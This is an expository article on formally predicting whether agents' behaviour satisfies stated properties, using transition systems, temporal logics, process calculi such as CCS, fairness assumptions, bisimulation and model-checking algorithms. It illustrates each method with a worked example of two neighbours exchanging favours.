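# Predicting whether an agent's behaviour will satisfy stated properties: process calculi, normative systems and BDI models

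## What is being predicted, and from what

In computer science, an agent is a system that chooses its own actions. It may be a program, a robot, or a person modelled as such a system. People who design or supervise agents often need to know in advance whether the agents' behaviour will have a certain property, such as two robots never entering the same corridor at once, or every order getting an answer. Testing rarely settles this because, when several processes run at once, events can happen in too many orders to try them all. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave this as a reason to look for proofs instead, and a proof requires a model of the behaviour.

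In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) ask the general question of to what degree the behaviour of an entity e will satisfy a property p. They write this degree of satisfaction as sd(p, e), where e may be one agent or a whole community. To model human values, they tie a value such as fairness to properties that a computer can check, then combine the degrees of satisfaction, weighted by importance, into a measure of how well e's behaviour fits the value. The measure depends on sd(p, e), but they only assume that this quantity is "attainable", on the ground that other fields have already dealt with the problem.

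A model of e, the system or agent whose behaviour is being predicted, can come from three sources. If e is a system of communicating entities, the model can come from a process calculus, a small formal language for describing processes that exchange messages. If e is a normative system, a group of agents governed by rules, the rules help identify the possible outcomes of the agents' interaction. If e is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and commitments, the model can come from reasoning methods developed for such agents.

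These are very different sorts of knowledge about e. A process calculus describes what the agents can do, norms describe what they may do, and a BDI model describes why an agent does one thing rather than another. They are comparable because all of them can produce a transition system.

### Two neighbours as a transition system

A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them, and it describes everything the modelled system can do. *Articulations and Products of Transition Systems and their Applications to Petri Net Synthesis* (2021) gives the usual definition, a tuple (S, →, T, ι). S is the set of states, T is the set of labels, and ι is the state in which the system starts. The arrow is a set of triples (s, t, s′), each meaning that the system can go from state s to state s′ by a step labelled t. A path is a finite or infinite sequence of states in which each follows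 from the one before by a single step. A state is reachable if it lies on some path from ι.

Osman and colleagues built uHelp, an app, in Barcelona so that people could find help within their social network, such as someone to lend chairs for a party. Osman and d'Inverno report that a community of single parents understood fairness in the app as balanced give and take, in which nobody should keep asking for help and never offer it. A version with only two neighbours, Ana and Ben, is small enough to check by hand. Either may ask the other for help, and the other helps or refuses. Let d be the number of times Ben has helped Ana minus the number of times Ana has helped Ben. With only two people, this number records the balance for both. Neither may ask for help that would take d above 3 or below −3, which keeps the model finite.

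A state then consists of the value of d and the answer to one question: is anyone waiting for a reply? If nobody is, the state is idle, and there are 7 idle states, one for each d from −3 to 3. Ana can be waiting only when d is between −3 and 2, since at 3 she may not ask, which makes 6 states. Ben can be waiting only when d is between −2 and 3, which makes another 6. The total is 19. The neighbours start idle at d = 0, and they can take these steps:

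| From | Step | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle, d | Ana asks | Ana waiting, d | d ≤ 2 |
| idle, d | Ben asks | Ben waiting, d | d ≥ −2 |
| Ana waiting, d | Ben helps | idle, d + 1 | none |
| Ana waiting, d | Ben refuses | idle, d | none |
| Ben waiting, d | Ana helps | idle, d − 1 | none |
| Ben waiting, d | Ana refuses | idle, d | none |

Each row applies at six values of d, so there are 36 steps. All 19 states are reachable, and none is a dead end. Even at d = 3, where Ana may not ask, Ben still can.

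Two histories that lead to the same state have the same possible futures, so the model treats Ben the same whether he has just refused Ana ten times in a row or has never refused her. Anyone who thinks past refusals matter has to include them in the state, which increases the number of states.

### Always, eventually, on all paths, on some path

To describe behaviour over time, we need terms that range over the points on a path and terms that range over several paths, and temporal logic has both. In the definitions below, φ stands for any statement that is true or false at a given point.

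- "Always φ", written G φ or □φ, means that φ holds now and at every later point of the path. "The balance never goes above 3" is a claim of this form.
- "Eventually φ", written F φ or ◇φ, means that φ holds now or at some later point of the path, with no limit on how much later. "Ben will help Ana sooner or later" is an example.
- "On all paths φ", written A φ, means that φ holds whichever way the system goes from the present state. "Whatever the two of them do, Ben will help Ana sooner or later" is a claim about all paths, and a much stronger one.
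- "On some path φ", written E φ, means that the system has at least one way of going on that makes φ true. "Ben might yet help Ana" is enough here.

The operators can be combined, as in "on all paths, always, on some path, eventually Ben helps Ana". This means "whatever has happened so far, it remains possible that Ben will help Ana", and it is true of the 19-state model. Even in the worst case, the idle state at d = 3, Ben can ask, Ana can help, Ana can ask and then Ben can help.

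Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) cannot express that sentence because it evaluates each path separately, and Lamport (1995), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, points out that it therefore cannot state that something is always possible. Branching-time logics such as CTL can, using the path operators A and E. Lamport asks whether such claims are worth proving, since knowing that Ben might help does not assure Ana that he will. He answers that they serve as a sanity check on the model. If the model contained a state from which Ben could never help again, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the table of steps.

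### Safety and liveness

Lamport divided the properties that one has to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if all of its sequences belong to the set. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

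Many properties belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Ben refuses Ana until she has helped him, and she does help him" splits into a ban (Ben does not help first) and a demand (Ana helps at some point). The two parts call for different proofs. To prove the safety part, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. To prove the liveness part, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall for ever.

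Two properties of the neighbours will serve from here on.

The balance property is a safety property that requires d to stay between −1 and 1 in every state on every path. It is one way to make "balanced give and take" precise. When Osman and d'Inverno discussed uHelp with a community that supports older people, they found that balanced give and take went against that community's values, because its volunteers expected to give help without getting any back. The volunteers wanted the work divided evenly among themselves. Someone therefore has to decide which property "fairness" stands for before anyone can predict whether behaviour will be fair.

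The response property is a liveness property. It requires that, on all paths, whenever one neighbour asks, the other eventually helps. Alpern and Schneider list the general form, under the name "guaranteed service", among their examples of liveness. The property allows refusals as long as help eventually follows. If Ana asks on Monday and Ben refuses, but he helps when she asks again on Thursday, the property is satisfied for both requests. Requiring that Ben never refuse would be a safety property.

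Helping is a step, while temporal logic normally describes facts that hold in states. The idle state at d = 1 is the same whether the neighbours reached it by a favour or by a refusal. *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) deals with this by translating the system into one whose states carry the action labels, so that the formulas can be applied as usual.

### Why both properties fail

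A weaker version of the balance property, that d always stays between −3 and 3, is an invariant because it holds at the start, where d = 0, and no step can break it. Only help changes d. Ben helps Ana only when she is waiting, which means d is at most 2, so his help raises it to at most 3. The same reasoning applies when Ana helps Ben. The proof fails with 1 in place of 3, because Ana can be waiting when d = 1, and Ben's help then raises d to 2. The shortest path to a violation has four steps: Ana asks, Ben helps, Ana asks, Ben helps. The balance is outside the permitted range in 10 of the 19 reachable states.

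The response property fails on an even simpler path, in which Ana asks, Ben refuses, and they repeat this for ever. The system alternates between two states, so no quantity that depends only on the state can keep falling until help arrives.

An even simpler failure is that Ana asks and then nothing happens. Verification researchers usually rule this out by assuming progress, which means that a system in a state with an outgoing step will eventually take a step. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) argue that no interesting liveness property holds without this assumption, and that people often make it without saying so. LTL and CTL build it in by evaluating formulas only on infinite paths. Progress ensures that Ben eventually replies, but not that he helps.

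The response property holds under a stronger assumption, strong fairness, which requires that any of the six kinds of step in the table that is available infinitely often also occurs infinitely often. Suppose Ben helped only finitely often. Then Ana could have asked only finitely often, which is possible only if the neighbours end up stuck at d = 3, where she may not ask. But at d = 3 Ben keeps asking, so by strong fairness Ana must eventually help him, which brings d down to 2 and lets her ask again. The same argument works with the names exchanged. Weak fairness is not enough, because it covers only steps that stay available without interruption, and "Ben helps" becomes unavailable each time the pair return to idle.

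The prediction now holds, but only if we assume strong fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a result of this kind as a conditional guarantee, and they warn that fairness may be a far-fetched assumption for ordinary implementations. In Ben's case, it means assuming that he will give in if Ana asks often enough, which is most of what she wanted to know. Fairness also doesn't help with the balance property, because the violation takes only four steps and fair behaviour afterwards can't undo it.

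The table includes no reason for Ben to help and no rule against refusing. A better prediction needs one or the other, which norms and BDI models can supply.

### The model, the agents and a single run

So far, the claim that the balance property fails applies only to a model with 19 states and 36 steps. Lamport insists that we reason about a mathematical model of a system, never the system itself. A proof about the model is as certain as any other mathematical proof, and it would remain so even if the model no longer matched Ana and Ben's actual situation.

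A prediction about the real neighbours also assumes that the model fits them, and how well it must fit depends on the claim. If a property holds on all paths of the model, and everything Ana and Ben actually do is a path of the model, then the property holds of Ana and Ben. But a property that fails on some path of the model may still hold of them. The model contains a path on which Ben refuses for ever, but the real Ben may never have refused anyone. The path shows only that the description of Ben doesn't exclude endless refusal.

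Suppose the observation is a log that the neighbours keep for six months. If d reaches 2 in April, the real pair have broken the balance property, and by Alpern and Schneider's definition nothing they do later can undo the violation. If d stays between −1 and 1 throughout the log, that doesn't show that the property will continue to hold, since the next two favours may both go to Ana. A finite log cannot show a violation of the response property. If Ana asked for help in March and had received none by June, help in July would still satisfy the property. For a log to be able to show that Ben has failed to respond, the property needs a deadline, such as "help within thirty days", which makes it a safety property.

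## Describing communicating agents with a process calculus

The table of steps in the 19-state model describes Ana and Ben jointly, so a modeller would have to rewrite it to add a third neighbour. With a process calculus, the modeller describes each agent separately, and a fixed set of rules determines what the agents can do together. Milner set out an early and still standard process calculus, CCS, in *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* (1980).

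### The language and its rules

An action in CCS is a name, such as `tick`, and a process is an expression built from actions. Two processes communicate by a handshake, in which one performs the sending half of an action while the other performs the receiving half. Textbooks print a bar over the sending half. In plain text it is easier to write `ask!` for sending and `ask?` for receiving, which is close to the notation of CSP, a related calculus.

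*Processes*, the opening chapter of Stirling's textbook *Modal and Temporal Properties of Processes* (2001), gives the rules for deriving statements of the form `E --a--> F`, which means that the process E can perform the action a and become the process F.

- **Prefix.** `a.E --a--> E`, without any condition. This licenses the first action of a sequence and nothing else, so in `a.b.E` the action b has to wait for a.
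- **Recursion.** If the modeller has defined P as E, then P can take every step that E can take. P may occur inside E, which is how a finite description produces endless behaviour. The clock `Cl = tick.Cl` ticks for ever.
- **Choice.** If `E --a--> G`, then `E + F --a--> G`, and the same goes for the steps of F. The first step settles the choice, and the other alternative disappears.
- **Parallel composition, moving alone.** If `E --a--> G`, then `E | F --a--> G | F`, and likewise for F. One component may move while the other stays where it is, so independent actions can happen in any order.
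- **Parallel composition, communicating.** If `E --a!--> G` and `F --a?--> H`, then `E | F --τ--> G | H`. Both components move at once. The label τ (tau) marks a completed internal action, which has no partner, so no third process can join in.
- **Restriction.** If `E --a--> G`, and the set K contains neither a nor its partner, then `E\K --a--> G\K`. Nobody outside can use the actions in K, but two components inside can still use them to communicate, because τ is never in K.

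A process can take exactly the steps that these rules derive. Its transition system has process expressions as states and these steps as transitions. Even a short description can produce an infinite system. For example, `Cnt = up.(Cnt | down.0)`, where 0 is the process that does nothing, gains another waiting `down` each time it performs `up`. No algorithm can answer every question about infinite systems of this kind.

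### Ana and Ben in three states

In a one-sided version of the neighbours example, only Ana asks for help and nobody keeps track of the balance. Ana sends a request. If she receives help, she signals `done` and starts again. If she receives a refusal, she starts again without signalling. Ben waits for a request and then helps or refuses.

```
Ana = ask!.(help?.done.Ana + refuse?.Ana)
Ben = ask?.(help!.Ben + refuse!.Ben)
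Neighbours = (Ana | Ben)\K,  where K = {ask, help, refuse}
```

The prefix rule lets the expression that defines Ana perform `ask!`, and the recursion rule lets Ana perform it too. She then becomes `help?.done.Ana + refuse?.Ana`. Ben can likewise perform `ask?` and become `help!.Ben + refuse!.Ben`. The two actions are partners, so the communication rule gives `Ana | Ben` a τ step. Restriction allows this step but blocks Ana from performing `ask!` by herself and Ben from accepting a request from anyone else.

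In the resulting state, the choice rule gives Ana two possible actions, `help?` and `refuse?`, and gives Ben `help!` and `refuse!`. Only matching actions can synchronise, so there are two possible τ steps. Synchronising on `help` leads to `(done.Ana | Ben)\K`, and synchronising on `refuse` leads back to the starting expression, `(Ana | Ben)\K`. After `help`, Ben is ready for another request, but Ana has to signal `done` first, so `done` is the only possible step.

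| State | Expression inside the restriction | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana and Ben | τ (ask) to Asked |
| Asked | Ana waiting for a reply, Ben about to reply | τ (help) to Helped, τ (refuse) to Start |
| Helped | Ana about to signal, Ben | done to Start |

That makes 3 states and 4 steps. The words in brackets are only comments, since the label on each of those steps is τ.

Without the restriction, `Ana | Ben` has 6 states and 20 steps, because either neighbour may also deal with some third party. Ana has 3 states and Ben has 2, and the parallel operator multiplies them, which is why large systems quickly become hard to check. Adding the restriction means assuming that nobody else is involved. If Ana also has a sister who helps her, the restricted 3-state system leaves out some of what Ana can do.

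*Processes* contains a larger example in which restriction makes the system safe. A level crossing consists of a road, a railway and a signal:

```
Road = car.up?.ccross!.down!.Road
Rail = train.green?.tcross!.red!.Rail
Signal = green!.red?.Signal + up!.down?.Signal
```

A car arrives, waits for the gates to open, and crosses, and then the gates close. A train arrives, waits for a green light, and crosses. If the three components ran without restriction on `green`, `red`, `up` and `down`, they would have 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 states. With the restriction, the crossing has 12 states, and a car and a train cannot both cross in any of them. After showing green, the signal cannot open the gates until it has received `red`. No component's definition contains the whole safety property, which follows from how the components communicate and can be found by deriving the transitions.

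### Formulas that look a few steps ahead

Because helping is a step, it was awkward to describe in temporal logic. Hennessy and Milner devised a logic that mentions actions directly. According to Stirling, in *Bisimulation and Logic*, they introduced it to make their definition of equivalence between processes more palatable. Its formulas are built from tt, which is always true, with "not", "or" and one new operator:

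- ⟨a⟩φ is true of a state if some a-step leads from it to a state where φ is true.

The other operators are abbreviations. The formula ff is always false, and "and" has its usual meaning. The formula [a]φ is short for "not ⟨a⟩ not φ" and is true of a state if every a-step from it leads to a state where φ is true. If there are no a-steps, [a]φ is automatically true, so [a]ff means that a is currently impossible. A dash stands for any action, and [−done]φ covers every action except `done`.

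In the state Asked, ⟨τ⟩⟨done⟩tt is true, because Ben may help and Ana can then signal. The formula [τ]⟨done⟩tt is false there, because Ben may refuse. Together, the formulas mean that Ana may get help after one request but has no guarantee of it.

Every formula in this logic has a fixed depth, which limits how many steps ahead it can describe. A formula with three nested operators, for example, can describe only the next three steps. The logic can express "Ben helps within ten requests", although the formula is tedious to write. It cannot express "Ben helps eventually" or "the car and the train never cross together", because the help or the violation might come after the last step the formula covers.

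### Least and greatest fixed points

Kozen's modal mu-calculus removes this limit by letting a formula refer to itself. Suppose X is the set of states from which `done` is inevitable. A state belongs to X if it has at least one step, and if every step other than `done` leads to a state that is also in X. As an equation, this is

X = ⟨−⟩tt ∧ [−done]X.

The part ⟨−⟩tt excludes dead ends, which would satisfy the rest automatically. For the neighbours, the equation has exactly two solutions: the set containing only Helped, and the set of all three states. The second is a solution because Start leads to Asked, Asked leads to Start and Helped, and no transition leaves the set.

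The smaller solution, written µX.⟨−⟩tt ∧ [−done]X, means that `done` is inevitable. The larger solution, written with ν in place of µ, means only that the system will not reach a dead end before `done`, which still allows it to refuse for ever. The same equation therefore gives a liveness property under µ and a safety property under ν, and for these neighbours the two differ on exactly the states in the refusal loop.

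Repeated substitution can find both solutions. For µ, the procedure starts with the empty set, substitutes it for X on the right-hand side, and repeats this with each result until nothing changes. For ν, it starts with the set of all states. This works because the mu-calculus allows X only under an even number of negations, so substituting a larger set never gives a smaller result. Stirling explains µ as finite looping, since each state that enters the set depends only on states that entered earlier, and following those dependencies back must end. With ν, the dependencies may loop for ever.

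"`done` always remains possible" needs both operators. The inner part, µY.⟨done⟩tt ∨ ⟨−⟩Y, is true of a state from which `done` can be reached. The whole formula requires this now and after every step:

νX.(µY.⟨done⟩tt ∨ ⟨−⟩Y) ∧ [−]X.

The rounds for its inner part and for inevitability go as follows.

| Round | States from which done can be reached | States from which done is inevitable |
|---|---|---|
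| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | Helped | Helped |
| 2 | Helped, Asked | Helped |
| 3 | Helped, Asked, Start | Helped |

In the middle column, Asked enters the set because one of its steps leads to Helped, and Start follows. The outer ν then begins with all three states and removes none, so "`done` always remains possible" holds at Start. In the right-hand column, Asked cannot enter because its refusal step leads to Start, which cannot enter before Asked. "`done` is inevitable" therefore fails at Start. If Ben's definition were `ask?.help!.Ben`, Asked would enter in round 2 and Start in round 3.

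The response property from the 19-state model combines a ν with a µ as well. *Modal Mu-Calculus*, a later chapter of Stirling's textbook, treats a property of the same shape, "whenever a coin is inserted, eventually an item is collected", and expresses it with two recursive equations, one for "whenever" and one for "eventually". With the neighbours there is a complication. The restriction has turned `ask` into τ, so a formula can no longer mention a request by name. If Ana first signals something visible, such as `want`, the property becomes

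νX.[want](µY.⟨−⟩tt ∧ [−done]Y) ∧ [−]X.

This fails too, because of the same loop. A modeller has to decide which actions to leave visible before writing the properties.

### What a fairness assumption would change

The only infinite path from Start that avoids `done` is the one in which Ana keeps asking and Ben keeps refusing for ever. The help step is available every time the system is in Asked, but on this path the system never takes it. Strong fairness, applied to each step, excludes such a path, so `done` is inevitable.

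The fairness assumption has to refer to the individual steps, or to the names they had before restriction hid them. After restriction, asking, helping and refusing all carry the label τ. Assuming that every label available infinitely often also occurs infinitely often would therefore not rule out endless refusal, since the refusal loop already performs τ infinitely often.

One way to add a fairness assumption is to change the property and leave the model alone. *An Executable Theory of Multi-Agent Systems Refinement* (Aştefănoaei, 2011) expresses fairness conditions as formulas of linear-time temporal logic to exclude infinite agent behaviours that are unlikely in practice. For the neighbours, the amended property would be "if help being available infinitely often implies that help occurs infinitely often, then `done` eventually occurs". An ordinary model checker can evaluate this property,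 and readers can see the assumption in it.

In a finite system, strong fairness for every step makes `done` inevitable if it always remains possible. An infinite path through finitely many states must visit some state infinitely often. By fairness, it takes every step out of that state infinitely often, so it also visits each of the next states infinitely often. The same reasoning extends to everything reachable from there, including a `done` step. For Ana and Ben, the first formula is true without fairness, but the second follows from it only if we assume fairness.

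Whether the fairness assumption is reasonable depends on what makes the choice. The signal at the level crossing, like Ben, can make the same choice every time, so a car can wait for ever while one train after another gets the green light. An engineer can fix this by building a signal that alternates when both a car and a train are waiting, which makes the assumption true. *Processes* also models a communication protocol in which the medium may lose a message and the sender then tries again. The model allows an endless series of losses, so assuming fairness amounts to assuming that the line is not dead, which a modeller can test. Nobody can rebuild Ben to alternate, and if he has privately decided never to help Ana, the fairness assumption is false however often she asks.

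### Why equal traces are not enough

Suppose that someone else describes Ben differently:

```
Moody = ask?.help!.Moody + ask?.refuse!.Moody
```

Ben and Moody can perform the same sequences of actions. A finite sequence of actions is called a trace, so a test that records only traces would not distinguish them. But after `ask?`, Ben can still perform either of two actions, while Moody has already committed to one.

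Now let them deal with a more insistent neighbour, who does not listen to refusals:

```
Insistent = ask!.help?.done.Insistent
```

With Ben, she always gets help. Nobody can receive his `refuse!`, and restriction prevents him from performing it alone, so only `help` can happen. With Moody, the system may get stuck after the first request, with him offering a refusal while she waits for help. Both "`done` is inevitable" and the absence of deadlock therefore hold with Ben but not with Moody. *Modal logic for concurrent processes*, a set of lecture slides, lists the absence of deadlock among its example properties, and one can write it as νX.⟨−⟩tt ∧ [−]X. Two components with the same traces can thus produce systems with different properties.

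The standard minimal example is the pair a.(b+c) and a.b + a.c, with the final 0s omitted. Both have the traces a, ab and ac, plus the empty trace. The formula [a]⟨b⟩tt is true of a.(b+c), because b is available after every a, but false of a.b + a.c, because the a on the right leads to a state that can perform only c.

Bisimulation is the comparison that takes such differences into account. A relation R between states is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates P to Q, two conditions hold for every action a:

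- If P can perform a and become P′, then Q can perform a and become some Q′ such that R relates P′ to Q′.
- If Q can perform a and become Q′, then P can perform a and become some P′ such that R relates P′ to Q′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. No bisimulation relates a.(b+c) and a.b + a.c. When the second process performs a and becomes c, the first can only match this by performing a and becoming b+c, which can perform b although c cannot.

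### Replacing one component by another

Bisimilar processes can look quite different on paper. Suppose Ben remembers whether he has helped an even or an odd number of times, without ever acting on it:

```
Even = ask?.(help!.Odd + refuse!.Even)
Odd = ask?.(help!.Even + refuse!.Odd)
```

This version has 4 states, while Ben has 2. We can show that Even is bisimilar to Ben by relating Ben to both Even and Odd, and relating Ben after a request to both Even after a request and Odd after a request. In each related pair, every step either state can take has a matching step from the other, and the two steps lead to a related pair.

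Hennessy and Milner proved that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of their logic. If each state has only finitely many steps with any given label, the converse also holds, so any two states that are not bisimilar differ on some formula. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2016) explains Milner's idea informally by saying that for any two programs that are not equivalent, some experiment can reveal the difference; the formula [a]⟨b⟩tt was one such experiment.

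Stirling shows that bisimilar processes also satisfy the same formulas of the whole mu-calculus, so they match in what is inevitable, what always remains possible and what never happens. They can differ in how many states they have, how many different a-steps a state has, and whether the graph contains a cycle. For example, a cyclic process is bisimilar to the infinite tree obtained by unrolling it. No mu-calculus formula can detect these differences. Janin and Walukiewicz proved that the mu-calculus can express every property that never distinguishes bisimilar states and is definable in monadic second-order logic, a richer language that can quantify over sets of states.

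Even can take Ben's place beside Ana because `(Ana | Even)\K` can match every step of `(Ana | Ben)\K`. If Ana moves alone, she can make the same move beside Even. If Ben takes part, alone or in a handshake, Even can perform the same action and reach a state bisimilar to Ben's new one, so the same rule yields a matching step. The restriction blocks the same labels in both systems. The argument also works in the other direction and repeats at every later state, so the two complete systems are bisimilar. Any mu-calculus property proved of Ana with Ben is therefore true of Ana with Even, and there is no need to check the larger system. The argument uses nothing particular to Ana, so it also holds beside Insistent or any other neighbour.

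If the set of actions is finite, each finite-state process has a characteristic formula in the mu-calculus, which is true of exactly the processes bisimilar to it. A program that checks formulas can therefore test whether a new component is a safe replacement by checking it against the old component's characteristic formula.

Bisimilarity is sometimes stricter than the designer wants. An implementation may be acceptable if it does only what the specification allows, even if it has fewer options. Aştefănoaei used this weaker relation for agents, counting an agent program as correct if each of its traces is also a trace of a more abstract agent. Trace inclusion preserves safety properties that concern traces alone, because a program with no new traces has no new way to break them. It does not protect against deadlock, because a version of Ben that answers no requests has only traces that the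 original Ben also has.

Another, riskier relaxation is to ignore τ steps, which are invisible from outside. The resulting relation is called observational equivalence. Under it, the three-state system of Ana and Ben is equivalent to `D = done.D`, a process that only signals `done` over and over. Some internal activity can lead to a `done` from each of the three states, which is all the relation requires. But `done` is inevitable in D and not in the original system, whose refusal loop the equivalence ignores along with the other τ steps. Similarly, the protocol with the unreliable medium is observationally equivalent to a simple copier that receives a value and sends it on, although the protocol may lose the message again and again. One exercise in *Processes* is to argue for and against saying that the two have the same observable behaviour. The possibility of repeated loss is a good argument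 against saying so when the aim is to predict whether the message arrives.

### What CSP and the pi-calculus add

The original Ben always helps `Insistent`, a neighbour who doesn't listen for refusals, even though Ben's definition allows him to refuse. The choice written with + is open to both parties, and `Insistent` settles it by accepting only help. If Ben is supposed to decide for himself, CCS can express this with internal steps, as in `ask?.(τ.help!.Ben + τ.refuse!.Ben)`. *Processes* models the loss of a message in the same way.

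Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) has one operator for choices that the environment can influence and another for choices that the process makes internally. *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes* (Hoare, Brookes and Roscoe, 1981) gave it a mathematical model designed to take full account of nondeterminism. The failures model, which is closely associated with CSP, describes a process by pairs, each made up of a trace and a set of actions that the process may refuse after that trace. After a, the process a.(b+c) cannot refuse b, whereas a.b + a.c can. This difference is enough to distinguish Ben from Moody without the state-by-state comparison that bisimulation uses.

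The pi-calculus deals with another limitation of CCS, which is that the modeller fixes in advance which channels an agent can use. Milner, Parrow and Walker (1992), in *A Calculus of Mobile Processes, I*, allowed agents to send channel names as messages, so the connections between agents can change. If Ben cannot help, he can send Ana the name of the channel on which Carla, a third neighbour, takes requests. Ana, who had no way of reaching Carla before, can then ask her for help. If the channel was private to Ben and Carla, it becomes private to the three of them. This is a more natural model of an app that finds help through people's social networks than a fixed list of who can ask whom. Receiving the channel's name doesn't give Ana access to everything Carla does, which is partly why Milner and colleagues chose to pass names rather than whole processes.

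### Which branch the agent takes

Milner and colleagues define a sum as an agent that behaves like one of its parts. Neither they nor the transition rules of CCS specify which one. The expression `help!.Ben + refuse!.Ben` is therefore the same whether Ben refuses once in a hundred times or always, and whether he refuses because he is ill or because he thinks Ana has had her turn.

A modeller who knows Ben's reason can write it into his definition. Let d again be the balance of favours, positive when Ben has given more, and suppose that he helps only while he isn't already ahead:

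```
Ben(d) = ask?.(if d < 1 then help!.Ben(d+1) else refuse!.Ben(d))
```

When this Ben is combined with the original Ana, starting from d = 0, he must help the first time she asks, so `done` is now inevitable. Ana never helps him in return in this version, so d stays at 1 and he refuses every later request, which means `done` does not always remain possible. Both answers have reversed. The condition d < 1 might be a rule of the app that Ben obeys, or his own view of what he owes Ana. The transition system is the same in either case, but a change in the rules would alter Ben's behaviour only in the first.

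## How a model checker computes the answer, and what it costs

A model checker is a program that decides whether a finite transition system, here one produced from a description of the agents, satisfies a property. The property is written as a formula, and the program checks whether it is true at the system's starting state. In many cases it also returns a path as evidence. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) presented an early model checker as a replacement for handwritten proofs, which were slow to construct and needed ingenuity.

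### Labelling states for CTL

In CTL, every "always" or "eventually" comes with its own "on all paths" or "on some path". Each part of a formula is therefore true or false of a state, whatever path led there, and a checker can treat it as a set of states. The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues takes the parts of the formula from the shortest to the longest and labels each state with the parts that are true in it. Atomic facts such as d = 2 come with the model, and labels for "not" and "and" follow from labels already in place. For "on some path, eventually φ", written EF φ, the checker works backwards:

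1. Label every state in which φ is true.
2. Find every unlabelled state that has a step to a labelled one, and label it too.
3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing.

This is the same computation as the least fixed point for "`done` can be reached". A model checker needs no separate procedure for AG φ ("on all paths, always φ"), because AG φ means that no path leads to a state where φ is false.

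In the 19-state model of Ana and Ben, the search for EF (d = 2) goes as follows.

| Round | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle, Ana waiting and Ben waiting, each at d = 2 | 3 |
| 1 | Ana waiting at 1, Ben waiting at 3 | 5 |
| 2 | idle at 1, idle at 3 | 7 |
| 3 | Ana waiting at 0, Ben waiting at 1 | 9 |
| 4 | idle at 0 | 10 |
| 5 to 10 | the other nine states | 19 |

The search adds the neighbours' starting state, idle at 0, in round 4, so they can reach a state with d = 2. If the checker records the step that led it to add each state, it can follow those steps forward from the start: Ana asks, Ben helps, Ana asks, Ben helps. This path is a counterexample to the balance property, which requires d to stay between −1 and 1. Because the search moves back one step per round, no shorter path leads from the start to d = 2.

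Clarke and colleagues added counterexamples to their checker after it was running, and found them useful for debugging. If the checker returned only "false", the modeller wouldn't know whether the agents are at fault or the table of steps contains a mistake. The counterexample here lists four named steps, so anyone who knows the neighbours can say whether those steps could really happen.

AF φ means that φ eventually holds on all paths, so finding one path to a state where φ holds is not enough to prove it. Clarke and colleagues use a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another and keeps the states of the current path on a stack. If the search returns to a state on the stack without having met φ, it has found a loop on which φ never holds. In the three-state version of the neighbours, the search for "help is inevitable" goes from Start to Asked. One step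 from Asked leads to Helped, but the other leads back to Start, which is still on the stack. Help is therefore not inevitable, and the counterexample is the loop in which Ana asks and Ben refuses.

The running time is at most proportional to the length of the formula times the total number of states and steps. The length counts every operator and operand. EF (d = 2) is short for "true until d = 2, on some path", so its length is 3, and the bound for the neighbours is 3 × (19 + 36) = 165 elementary operations, up to a constant factor. More processors may not help much. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) proves that the problem is P-complete even for formulas with only one kind of temporal operator. P-complete problems are among the hardest solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that they have no fast parallel solution.

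### Checking only the fair paths

CTL cannot express "Ben eventually helps on every fair path", so Clarke and colleagues redefined its path operators to cover only fair paths. The method depends on strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. Every infinite path through a finite system eventually stays inside one of them. To determine whether Ben eventually helps on every fair path, the checker deletes the states where he has helped and looks for a remaining component in which a fair path could stay forever.

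For Ana and Ben, deleting Helped leaves only the loop between Start and Asked. Strong fairness excludes that loop, so help is inevitable. The 1986 checker did not yet support strong fairness, although its designers sketched the extension. It handled only conditions that require certain states to recur infinitely often.

They tried it on a 251-state version of the Alternating Bit Protocol, in which a sender repeats each message until the receiver acknowledges it. The checker at first rejected the specification because the line could lose the same message every time. It accepted the specification once they considered only paths that return to the initial state infinitely often. This condition comes close to assuming that messages get through, so the result mostly shows that the protocol keeps messages in the right order and doesn't confuse a repeated message with a new one.

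### An automaton for the violations of an LTL formula

An LTL formula describes a whole path, so labelling single states is not enough. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a path step by step. Since the paths are infinite, there is no last state at which to accept or reject. A Büchi automaton therefore accepts a path if some way of reading it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, compares this to a green light that has to come on infinitely many times.

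To check a property, the program builds an automaton for its negation, so that the automaton accepts exactly the violations. The response property requires, among other things, that whenever Ana asks, Ben eventually helps. A violation is a path on which Ana asks at some point and Ben never helps afterwards. An automaton with two states can recognise it:

- In the state *watching*, it may read any step and stay where it is. When it reads "Ana asks", it may instead move to *owed*.
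- In the state *owed*, which is accepting, it may read any step except "Ben helps", and it stays in *owed*.

The automaton makes a separate attempt for each request, testing whether it goes unanswered. If the request is answered, "Ben helps" leaves the automaton with no move and that attempt fails. A path counts as a violation if at least one attempt succeeds.

The checker then runs the model and the automaton side by side. Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs a model state with an automaton state. This gives 19 × 2 = 38 pairs, of which 36 are reachable. A violation exists if the product has a reachable loop through an accepting state. The search soon finds one. Ana asks at d = 0, the automaton moves to *owed*, Ben refuses, Ana asks again, and the same pair recurs. The counterexample is a finite path to the loop plus the loop itself, so even an endless violation has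 a finite description.

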